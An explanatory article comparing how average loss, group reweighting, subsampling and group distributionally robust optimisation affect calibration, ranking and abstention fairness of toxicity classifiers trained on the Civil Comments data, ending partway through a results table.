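# How the training objective decides where a toxicity classifier is unfair: average loss, reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation compared

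## Toxicity scores, identity labels and the Civil Comments data

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives an online comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Developers intend the score as a probability, so a comment that scores 0.8 should have an 80% chance of being called toxic by human raters. Websites use these classifiers because they receive far more text than their staff can read. Harmless comments that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people often score too high, and a site that acts on the scores will then remove or delay more of them.

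The unfairness comes partly from the data and partly from the training objective, which is the quantity that training reduces. This is usually the average error over all training comments, and minimising it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In reweighted ERM, a developer multiplies the error on comments from rare groups by a fixed larger weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates, at each stage of training, on whichever group currently has the highest error. The three objectives produce scores that are unfair in different places, even when a developer applies them to the same comments and the same neural network.

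### What sites do with a score

The simplest way for a site to use a score is to remove every comment above a threshold, such as 0.8. A site can also sort its comments so that moderators read the highest-scoring ones first, or handle the clear cases automatically and leave the uncertain ones to a person.

Who is harmed by an inaccurate score depends on how the site uses the scores. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, consider a classifier that gives a high score to any comment containing the word "gay". If a site removes comments above a threshold, its readers will find it harder to discuss topics for which they would naturally use the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, these comments are published first and other commenters wait longer. If the site publishes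 all its reviewed comments in one batch, the inaccurate scores may not harm any author.

Leaving uncertain cases to people also requires the classifier to be less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on two recent systems, Jev and Laya, which can read a written policy as a language model does but return a category or a probability instead of free text. They kept only the decisions with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, then measured how many remained and how accurate those were. Jev's confidence was useful for selecting decisions this way in several settings, though it was not consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful for telling errors from correct decisions.

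Moderation in 2026 relies on both purpose-built classifiers and language models. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw is retiring the service, which stays active until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported in March 2026 that Meta is moving enforcement to tools built on large language models. By June, Meta said AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

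A language model can do the same job as an older classifier and produce the same kind of score. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models examined in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), takes a comment and a written policy and returns a probability that the comment violates the policy. It computes this from the probabilities it assigns to the answers "Yes" and "No", and the usual threshold is 0.5. The same questions about thresholds, ordering and confidence therefore also apply to language models. Purpose-built classifiers are still in use. Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, one of which used the Civil Comments dataset.

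### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, its operators left the public comments in an open archive. According to TensorFlow's documentation for the dataset, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites around the world. Jigsaw then had crowd workers label about 1.8 million of them for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the labelling process.

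The raters used a definition of toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. They rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", without seeing the comment it replied to. The published toxicity value is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic, so three raters out of ten gives a value of 0.3. Training a classifier normally requires yes-or-no labels, and researchers usually set the threshold at 0.5. A comment that almost half the raters found toxic then gets the same label as one that no rater found toxic. How reliable the labels are also matters for the conflict between different kinds of fairness.

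About 450,000 of the comments also have identity labels. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from lists covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Borkan and colleagues preferred this to a keyword search because people recognise that "same-sex marriage" concerns gay people even where the word "gay" is missing. The labels describe the text rather than its writer, and the archive contains no user identifiers. Researchers can therefore use the data to test whether a classifier treats comments about Muslims worse than others, but not whether it treats comments written by Muslims worse.

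Jigsaw used earlier models to choose some comments that were likely to mention an identity, so that raters would see them often. The quarter of the archive with identity labels is therefore not a random sample.

### How an identity word becomes evidence

Toxicity is much more common in comments that mention some identities than in comments overall. The counts and percentages below come from Borkan and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

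| Comments that mention | Number | Share labelled toxic | Odds of toxicity, relative to all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% | 1.8 |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% | 2.0 |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% | 3.1 |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% | 3.4 |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% | 4.6 |

A group's toxicity rate, or base rate, is the share of its comments labelled toxic. If a classifier's only input were whether a comment mentions homosexual people, its best estimate of the probability of toxicity would be 0.284 for comments that do and about 0.08 for those that do not. Both estimates would be correct, even though nearly 72% of the comments that mention homosexual people are not labelled toxic.

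A real classifier sees all the words, and the effect of the base rate is easiest to follow on the scale of odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1−p), and the logarithm of the odds is called the logit. Neural classifiers compute their output on the logit scale and convert it to a probability at the last step. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Take a comment with some heated wording that would give it a score of 0.20 in an average thread, which is odds of 0.25. If the classifier has learned to multiply the odds by 4.6 whenever a comment mentions gay people, the odds become 1.15 and the score 0.53. The mention alone has carried the comment across a threshold of 0.5. (A network that reads words in context does not literally add up one contribution per word, so this is only a first approximation.)

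Dixon and colleagues found that early classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". With enough examples, a classifier could learn to tell "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description, but they explain that scarce data give it no error signal that would force it to do so. The word appeared in 3% of toxic comments in the training set but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. About 9.6% of the comments in a test set from the same source were toxic. If the training set was similar, more than half of its comments containing "gay" were toxic. Not every identity term was skewed this way, since "feminist" appeared in 0.05% of both toxic comments and all comments.

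To test whether this imbalance was the cause, Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing the affected terms from Wikipedia articles and added them to the training data as harmless examples. This brought the share of toxic comments for each term into line with the dataset as a whole. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages added instead. They then scored 77,000 sentences, half toxic and half harmless, made by inserting different identity terms into templates. The original model gave the toxic sentence the higher score in 95.2% of toxic–harmless pairs, the rebalanced model in 96.0% and the control in 94.6%, averaged over ten training runs each. The gain is small, but it came from the balance rather than the extra text, since the control had just as much extra text and did slightly worse than the original. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the rebalanced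 model did about as well as the original.

Jigsaw used the same remedy in Perspective. On artificial sentences, the first version of the classifier scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" below a toxic sentence about another identity in only 43% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The sixth version did so in 91%. Borkan and colleagues, who report both figures, also compared the two versions on Civil Comments. The sixth version did better on short comments for most identities, but the change was much smaller across comments of all lengths, and they say the remedy may not have generalised to longer ones. Finding new harmless text is also laborious. Developers can instead change the training objective to try to get a similar effect from the comments they already have.

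### Three kinds of fairness, on one comment

The invented comment "The two gay dads next door fixed my fence and wouldn't take a cent" belongs to an identity group, the set of comments that mention gay or lesbian people. To say that its score is too high, we need a comparison set, called the background. Borkan and colleagues count every comment outside the identity group as background, including comments about other identities. The experiment described below uses only comments that mention no identity as background.

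Suppose the comment about the fence scores 0.35, while a background comment reading "Only a moron would print this column" scores 0.30. A moderator working down from the highest score will reach the fence comment before the insult. This is a failure of ordering, also called ranking. Ordering is fair when harmless comments about gay people score below toxic background comments as often as harmless background comments do. Ordering depends only on which score is higher, so adding the same amount to every comment's logit would change all the scores but not the order.

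A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates of toxicity, so that 35% of the comments that score 0.35 are labelled toxic. This might hold for the background while only 15% of the comments about gay people with the same score are toxic. A site that chose its threshold based on typical comments would then unknowingly apply a harsher rule to comments about gay people. A calibration check on the whole dataset would hardly reveal the problem, since comments that mention homosexual people make up only 0.6% of Civil Comments.

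The meaning of a toxicity score can depend heavily on the base rate of toxic comments. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Even if a score of 0.7 were the correct probability for such a set, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.17 on a news site where 8% of comments are toxic. The scores would still rank the comments well, but anyone who read 0.7 as a probability would be badly misled.

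The third kind of fairness concerns abstention, which means leaving low-confidence comments to a person. Confidence here is the larger of p and 1−p, so it is lowest at a score of 0.5 and rises towards 0 and 1. The fence comment scores 0.35, which gives it a low confidence of 0.65. A site that sends its least certain decisions to a moderator would probably send this one, and the moderator would let it through. Had the comment scored 0.97, the site would have removed it without human review. Abstention therefore helps a group only to the extent that the classifier's mistakes on that group are low-confidence. If the classifier makes high-confidence mistakes on comments about gay people and low-confidence mistakes on other comments, most of the benefit of human review goes to the other comments.

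### The experiment of Surana (2026)

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, May 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the three training objectives on all three kinds of fairness. Its results appear below under the relevant measures, and all come from the same design.

Surana drew 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, converted the toxicity and identity values to binary labels using a threshold of 0.5, and split the sample into 160,000 comments for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Surana trained DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, under ERM, reweighted ERM and group DRO, each time for two epochs (passes through the training comments) in batches of 16. Surana then tried several repairs on the finished models, including adjusted thresholds and abstention.

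The two fairness objectives require the training comments to be sorted into groups. Surana grouped them by toxicity label and the first identity each one mentions, so one group might be "mentions Muslims, not toxic". This simplifies comments that concern several identities. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, give the example of a post saying that women and non-white people are disadvantaged in hiring, which annotators marked as being about Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern and Native American people. Surana's rule would count such a comment towards only one of its groups, and Surana acknowledges that this may understate harms to people who belong to several.

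The test set had 18,217 background comments and eight identity groups: Jewish (83 comments), gay or lesbian (129), Black (146), Muslim (247), white (276), Christian (474), male (506) and female (566). Identities with fewer than 50 test comments, such as Hindu and atheist, were too rare to report. The counts add up to 20,644, but the test set has only 20,000 comments, so some comments must count in more than one group. This does not quite fit the description of the method. The most likely explanation is that Surana used the first mention for training and every mention for testing.

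Most of the background comments were probably never checked for mentions of identity. A random sample of 20,000 comments from the whole dataset should contain about 590 that mention women and 120 that mention gay or lesbian people, and Surana's contains 566 and 129. It therefore seems to come from all 1.8 million comments, of which raters checked only about a quarter for identity. Some of the unchecked comments in the background will mention Muslims or gay people, though the number is likely to be modest because Jigsaw steered its raters towards comments with identity content. If anything, including them in the background should make the differences between it and the identity groups look smaller than they are.

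Surana estimated the uncertainty of each result using a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. For each resample, Surana drew a new test set at random from the existing one, allowing repeated comments, and recomputed the measure. The middle 95% of the 1,000 values form the confidence interval. The resampling is paired, meaning that every method is scored on the same redrawn comments, which makes differences between methods easier to detect. The intervals for the small groups are still wide. Four of the eight groups (Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay or lesbian) contain fewer than 50 toxic test comments, too few for Surana to report how well the classifier recognises toxic comments about them. A bootstrap over test comments also cannot show how much the scores would change if Surana retrained the same model from another random start. Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times to capture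 that variation.

The study has one author and covers one small model family. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, while the version of ShieldGemma examined in *Policy Over Purpose* has nine billion. Surana thinks the patterns probably come from the training objectives and would appear in other architectures too, but says that larger models still need testing. The fairness results also come from a single dataset. Surana ran the ERM model on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, but it performed close to chance, which was too poor for a comparison between groups.

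## What average loss and reweighted loss teach a classifier

Surana's three models differ in how the training objective adds up the errors. For a single comment, the error is the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the score p and the label y (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic):

loss(p, y) = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

The loss on a toxic comment is 0.11 if the classifier gives it a score of 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average of this loss over all N training comments, (1/N) · Σ loss(pᵢ, yᵢ), so every comment has equal weight.

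### The score that minimises average loss

Suppose raters would label as toxic a share q of all comments with a certain wording. If a classifier gives these comments the score p, its average loss on them is −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p). The slope of this curve is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only where p = q. The ideal score under ERM is therefore the true probability of toxicity. For example, if q is 0.30, the average loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.30, 0.69 at 0.50 and 0.76 at 0.10.

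A classifier that reached this ideal for every wording would be calibrated in every identity group, even though the objective doesn't refer to groups. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, note that this requires a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, which they do not expect in practice. Without assuming such a network, they prove the weaker result that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, the network with the lowest loss is well calibrated on every large enough group that a smaller network could identify. They warn against concluding that minimising loss is enough to make a classifier fair, because the theorem concerns the best network of a given size, which ordinary training may not find.

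The theorem guarantees less for smaller groups because it limits a group's error multiplied by the group's share of the data. For the 0.6% of Civil Comments that mention homosexual people, a limit of 0.001 on this product would still allow scores to be off by 0.16 on average.

Average accuracy hides small groups in the same way. Calling every harmless comment about gay people toxic would raise a classifier's overall error rate by at most 0.44 percentage points. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a classifier with a test error of 1% could get an entire minority group wrong.

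Better scores for a small group still lower the average loss, but only slightly, and the network has few examples to learn from. If Surana's 160,000 training comments resemble the whole dataset, about 1,000 of them mention gay or lesbian people. With 16 comments in a batch, only about one batch in ten contains such a comment, and the updates from the other nine don't take into account how the network scores the group.

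### Weighting the loss by training group

In reweighted ERM, the weight on each comment's loss depends on its training group, such as "mentions Muslims, not toxic":

(1/N) · Σ w(gᵢ) · loss(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Surana sets w = N/(G · n_g), where G is the number of training groups and n_g is the number of comments in group g. The weights in each group then add up to N/G, so a group of 300 comments has as much total weight as a group of 100,000. To stop very rare groups from dominating, Surana caps the weights at 50.

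The table below shows roughly how large these weights are. It scales the counts and toxicity rates from Borkan and colleagues to Surana's training set, uses the overall 8% toxicity rate for the background, and assumes 20 training groups for illustration.

| Training group | Approximate number of comments | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No identity, not toxic | 134,000 | 0.06 |
| No identity, toxic | 11,700 | 0.7 |
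| Mentions gay people, not toxic | 700 | 11 |
| Mentions gay people, toxic | 280 | 29 |

A toxic comment about gay people counts almost 500 times as much as a harmless background comment, but only about 2.5 times as much as a harmless comment about gay people. In the background, a toxic comment counts about 11.5 times as much as a harmless one. The smaller ratio for comments about gay people is meant to stop the classifier from scoring harmless ones too high.

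### How the weights move a score

Take again a wording with true probability q, and suppose the text itself shows which identity it mentions. Let w₁ be the weight for toxic comments about that identity and w₀ the weight for harmless ones. The average weighted loss is

−w₁ · q · log p − w₀ · (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

Setting the slope to zero gives p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) · q/(1 − q). In logits, this is

logit(p) = logit(q) + log(w₁/w₀)

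The ideal reweighted score is therefore the true probability, shifted on the log-odds scale by a constant that depends on the identity. With Surana's weights, N and G cancel out of the ratio, and the constant is log(n₀/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and toxic comments about that identity. It is log(0.92/0.08) = +2.44 at a toxicity rate of 8%, and log(0.716/0.284) = +0.93 at 28.4%, the rate for comments that mention homosexual people.

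| True probability of toxicity | Ideal reweighted score, background | Ideal reweighted score, mentions gay people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Reweighting raises all the scores, but it raises those of background comments more, so comments about gay people fall by about 1.5 logits relative to the background. This matches the 4.6-fold increase in the odds that a mention of gay people produces under ERM, since log 4.6 is about 1.5. Reweighting cancels what the classifier learns from the identity's toxicity rate and leaves the evidence in the rest of the wording. A comment that scores 0.5 is now as likely to be toxic as the average comment in its group, a probability of 0.08 for background comments and 0.284 for comments about gay people.

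The formula also shows that weighting comments only by their toxicity label has no such effect, because w₁/w₀ is then the same for every identity. All logits move by the same amount, and in the ideal case the order of the comments does not change. Weighting by broad groups gives a partial correction. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the counts for a widely used version of Civil Comments that pools eight identities into one group. It has 90,337 harmless and 17,784 toxic comments that mention an identity, and 148,186 harmless and 12,731 toxic comments that mention none. The shifts are +1.63 and +2.45, so comments about gay people fall by only 0.8 logits relative to the background. Comments about Christians fall by the same amount, although they may need a different correction.

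Surana's cap can also weaken the correction. With 20 training groups, it applies to any group of fewer than 160 comments. Without the cap, an identity with 80 toxic and 320 harmless comments would have weights of 100 and 25 and a shift of +1.39. The cap lowers the first weight to 50 and the shift to +0.69, so this identity's scores are lower than they would be without it. If both of an identity's groups have fewer than 160 comments, both weights are 50 and the shift is zero.

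### Weights designed for identity terms

A developer can remove the effect of the identity without raising all the other scores. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) treat the link between identity terms and toxicity as selection bias. They imagine an ideal collection of comments in which toxicity is equally common whatever identity a comment mentions. They treat the real dataset as a sample from this collection, where a comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and identity terms.

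Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that weighting each comment by Q(y)/P(y|z) gives the average loss on the ideal collection. P(y|z) is the observed share of comments with identity terms z that have the label y, and Q(y) is that label's share of the ideal collection. The proof works because this fraction equals the comment's probability in the ideal collection divided by its probability in the real data. They set Q(y) to the label's overall rate in the dataset.

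For comments that mention gay people, the weights would be 0.08/0.284 = 0.28 for toxic comments and 0.92/0.716 = 1.28 for harmless ones. The shift is log(0.28/1.28), or −1.5. A background with a toxicity rate of 8% has weights of 1 and no shift. A comment with a true probability of 0.30 keeps its score of 0.30 in the background but scores 0.09 if it mentions gay people. The logit gap between the group and the background is the same as with Surana's weights, but the weights are far less extreme. The group also keeps its original small share of the total weight, so this method does less to increase the group's influence on training.

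Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the full Civil Comments data with a small recurrent network, averaging over ten training runs. They estimated P(y|z) from the identity labels and the length of each comment. They measured bias on sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms. For each term, they took the difference between its false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) and the overall rate, and summed the absolute differences. The total fell from 3.09 to 0.09. The corresponding total for missed toxic sentences fell from 3.32 to 2.54, a change that was not statistically significant. On ordinary test comments, the AUC (the probability that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one) fell slightly but significantly, from 0.928 to 0.922.

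They also compared the weights with Dixon and colleagues' remedy, which adds 15,249 comments from the Wikipedia data to balance the identity terms. This reduced the total difference in false positives to 0.18 and left the AUC at 0.928. The weights did about as well on the templates without extra text, but slightly worse on real comments.

The templates give both remedies an advantage because toxicity is equally common for every identity term in them, as in the imagined ideal collection. In the real data, toxicity rates differ between terms, and it is debatable whether that difference is a bias to remove. If comments about gay people on news sites really are abusive more often, the higher toxicity rate accurately describes those sites, and the weighted scores understate it by design.

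### What large networks do with the weights

The ideal shift describes Surana's reweighted model poorly. That shift should raise the score of any comment about an identity with a toxicity rate below 50%. But the average score of harmless comments that mention white people fell from 0.21 under ERM to 0.13 under reweighting. The share of these comments that scored above 0.99 also rose, from none to 3.8%. One comment, which compared how often the police shoot white and black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99, an increase of almost 4 logits. At least 50 of the 276 test comments about white people are toxic, so if the training comments are similar, the ideal shift is at most 1.5 logits, which would raise that comment's score to only about 0.91.

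The derivation assumes that the network sees many comments with the same wording and must give them all one score. In practice, almost every comment is unique and has a single label. A large network can learn to score each toxic training comment near 1 and each harmless one near 0, which brings the loss close to its minimum whatever positive weights are used. Heavy weights may then mainly determine which comments the network memorises first. This would fit the extreme scores in Surana's results, though two epochs leave little time for memorising. Comparing each group's scores on training and test comments would show whether memorisation is the cause.

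Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how long such weights affect a network. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs, with 17 different weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, for most of the weightings, they could no longer distinguish the result from unweighted training. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time, so the weights seem to have mattered no more than chance. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the first figure uses a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting.)

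The effect of the weights also faded for BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. With the most extreme weights, this took more than 100 epochs, whereas developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four. Flipping 5% of the labels in the image experiment did not restore the effect, which is relevant to toxicity classifiers because their labels are noisy too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, did restore some of it. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the strength of the fairness correction would then depend on an unrelated setting.

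The effect of the weights fades as margins grow during training. Once a network classifies a comment correctly by a margin of m logits, the loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by 29 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 29, or 3.4 logits. This reduction matters a great deal when typical margins are 2 or 3 logits and hardly at all when they are 50. A network that fits all its training data can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by increasing every margin, so the weights gradually become irrelevant. In linear models, the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side, whatever their weights.

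*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains Byrd and Lipton's results formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the pessimistic conclusion to very wide networks, which it approximates with linear ones. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), the earlier failures all involve losses that, like cross-entropy, shrink exponentially as the margin grows.

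These results describe the end of a very long training run. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) argues that even linear models approach the weight-independent boundary extremely slowly, so the theory has little bearing on a network that stops training sooner. Surana stopped after two epochs, when the weights should still have had a strong effect. The failure to fit the formula therefore more likely comes from how the network treats a few heavily weighted comments than from the weights losing their effect.

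Memorising rare examples can cancel the benefit of reweighting and also make a classifier less accurate on new examples from the same group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, weighting each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. About 98% of the men in the data are not blond. A large network can treat being male as evidence against blond hair and memorise the few blond men, which requires less memorisation than learning what hair looks like in every photograph. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, with the same kind of weighting.

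The shortcut is weaker in Civil Comments, where most comments about gay people are harmless, so a network that equated "gay" with "toxic" would have to memorise most of them as exceptions. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger networks did worse on the worst group only when the exceptions were rare enough and the shortcut informative enough. The result for photographs may therefore not hold for Civil Comments.

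Direct tests on Civil Comments found a similar danger in long training. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT until it fitted the training comments almost perfectly, multiplying the loss on toxic comments by 7.85 to balance the two labels. As training continued, accuracy on the worst training group collapsed to about the same level as training without weights. They attribute this to overfitting on rare toxic comments, and say that stopping at the right moment seems to prevent it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found the same collapse when they balanced combinations of label and identity, which is closer to what Surana did.

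A developer must therefore choose a stopping point as well as the weights. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and their best group-balanced run on Civil Comments stopped after about three epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate controls how much each batch changes the network. Surana's rate started five times higher and fell to zero, although the two experiments also differ in network and batch size. The best weights may also differ from the inverse of group size. *Importance Tempering* (2022), which proposes a different way to make weights effective in large networks, finds that the best setting depends on how the training data differ from the data the model will be used on.

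### Removing comments instead of weighting them

Subsampling balances the training groups by randomly discarding comments from all but the smallest, and the developer then trains with ordinary ERM. In the ideal case, it produces the same scores as Surana's uncapped weights. If a group has n₀ harmless and n₁ toxic comments, keeping equal numbers of each multiplies the odds of toxicity by n₀/n₁, so the logit shift is again log(n₀/n₁).

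Reweighting and subsampling affect real networks differently. Reweighting keeps every training point, so a network that fits all the points can end up with the same boundary as before. Subsampling removes some of the points that determine the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain why this can help in linear classifiers. A large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one because more points are drawn from it. These examples push the boundary towards the small group, and reducing the groups to the same size corrects the shift. In their analysis, the benefit disappears if the data have no tails, as in a uniform distribution.

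In the hair experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on only 3.4% of the photographs, and its error was 15.1% on the worst group and 11.1% overall. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the photographs, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Idrissi and colleagues used four datasets, including Civil Comments, to measure how much each method depends on careful tuning. Without early stopping or strong regularisation, average accuracy on the worst group fell by 12 points for group reweighting but by only 1.5 points for group subsampling.

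In their experiments, reweighting meant drawing rare comments more often, which they note resembles subsampling if training stops early. Their best reweighted model for the photographs had trained on only about 44% of the majority examples when it stopped. Surana multiplied the loss instead, so the network trained on every background comment in each epoch.

The more finely a developer divides the data, the more of it subsampling tends to discard. With the four broad groups of Civil Comments, the smallest has 12,731 comments, so subsampling keeps about 51,000 of 269,000, or 19%. It discards far more when each combination of identity and label is a separate group, as in Surana's design. If the smallest of 20 groups had 100 comments, only 2,000 of the 160,000 training comments would remain, and the network would have little text to learn toxicity from.

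LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards some of the larger class and then draws the two classes equally often. On Civil Comments, keeping three harmless comments for every toxic one worked better than full subsampling or weighting. They balanced only the toxicity labels, so in the ideal case their method would move all identities by the same amount. Correcting for identity would require applying the same compromise within each identity group, which may contain only a few hundred toxic comments.

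## How group distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst group

Reweighting and subsampling require a developer to decide before training how much each group should count, usually based on its size. But a small group can be easier to classify than a large one. Group DRO instead sets the weights during training, according to how badly the classifier is currently doing on each group.

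### The objective

Let L_g be the average loss on training group g, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Group DRO looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

min over models of (max over groups g of L_g)

Suppose three groups make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the comments. Model A has losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90 on them, and model B has losses of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. Model A is better under ERM because its average loss is 0.12, compared with 0.41 for B. Model B is better under group DRO because its worst-group loss is 0.50, compared with 0.90 for A.

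The same objective can be written with weights q_g that are never negative and add up to 1:

min over models of (max over weights q of Σ q_g · L_g)

The two forms are equivalent because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The method is called distributionally robust because each choice of q describes a mix of comments, and a model with a low worst-group loss has a low loss on every such mix, including one in which comments about Muslims are ten times as common. Developers need the group labels only for training, so the finished classifier can score comments without them.

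### The algorithm, step by step

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm for this objective that later work widely uses. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training group at random, with every group equally likely, and then draw a comment from it.
2. Compute the loss on that comment and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
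3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network, scaled by the group's new weight.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) first summarises the idea as a simpler method, which finds the worst group and trains only on that. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their gradual updates avoid sudden switches between groups and add less than 5% to the training time.

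The table shows three updates for four groups, using invented scores. It uses η = 0.5, far larger than a developer would choose, to make the changes visible.

| Comment drawn | Score | Loss | Background, not toxic | Background, toxic | Mentions gay people, not toxic | Mentions gay people, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mentions gay people, not toxic | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.378 | 0.207 |
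| Background, not toxic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.376 | 0.206 |
| Mentions gay people, toxic | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.347 | 0.269 |

The first comment is harmless but scores 0.70, so its group's weight rises from 0.250 to 0.378, and the network takes a comparatively large step towards scoring such comments lower. The second comment already has a good score, so it hardly changes anything. Because a loss is never negative, drawing a group never lowers its weight, which falls only when other groups gain more.

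After many updates, a group's weight is proportional to exp(η × the sum of the losses recorded for it). If the algorithm draws every group equally often, the sums differ only because some groups are harder than others. Otherwise, the sums also grow faster for groups it draws more often, which matters for Surana's experiment.

### How it differs from reweighting

Reweighted ERM gives each training group the same total weight throughout training. Under group DRO, a large group can gain weight if it is hard, and a tiny group can lose nearly all its weight if it is easy. The weights keep changing because, as the network improves on the worst group, that group's loss falls until another group becomes the worst. In the ideal end state, all groups that still have weight share the same highest loss, and any group with a lower loss has zero weight.

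Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, which roughly means that it has a single valley, the group DRO solution also minimises an average of the losses with some set of fixed weights. A developer could in principle use those weights from the start, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first, so inverse group size is only a guess at them.

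The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points. One model is a compromise, with a worst loss of 0.6. Two others each fit one point well and have a loss of 1.0 on the other point. If we take the loss on the well-fitted point to be zero and the compromise's loss to be 0.6 on both points, then any weighted average is 0.6 for the compromise and at most 0.5 for the better of the other two. No fixed weights can therefore select the compromise, even though it has the lowest worst loss.

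For convex losses, the algorithm is also guaranteed to approach the lowest possible worst-group loss. If we average the model's parameters over T updates, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee does not cover deep networks such as DistilBERT, because their losses are not convex.

### Why it fails without regularisation

Once a large network fits all its training data, even the largest group loss is close to zero, leaving group DRO nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on the celebrity photographs described above (CelebA), on a set of bird photographs, and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI, a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a classifier can wrongly treat them as proof of a contradiction. The smallest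 group, implied sentences that contain such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

| Dataset and training | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
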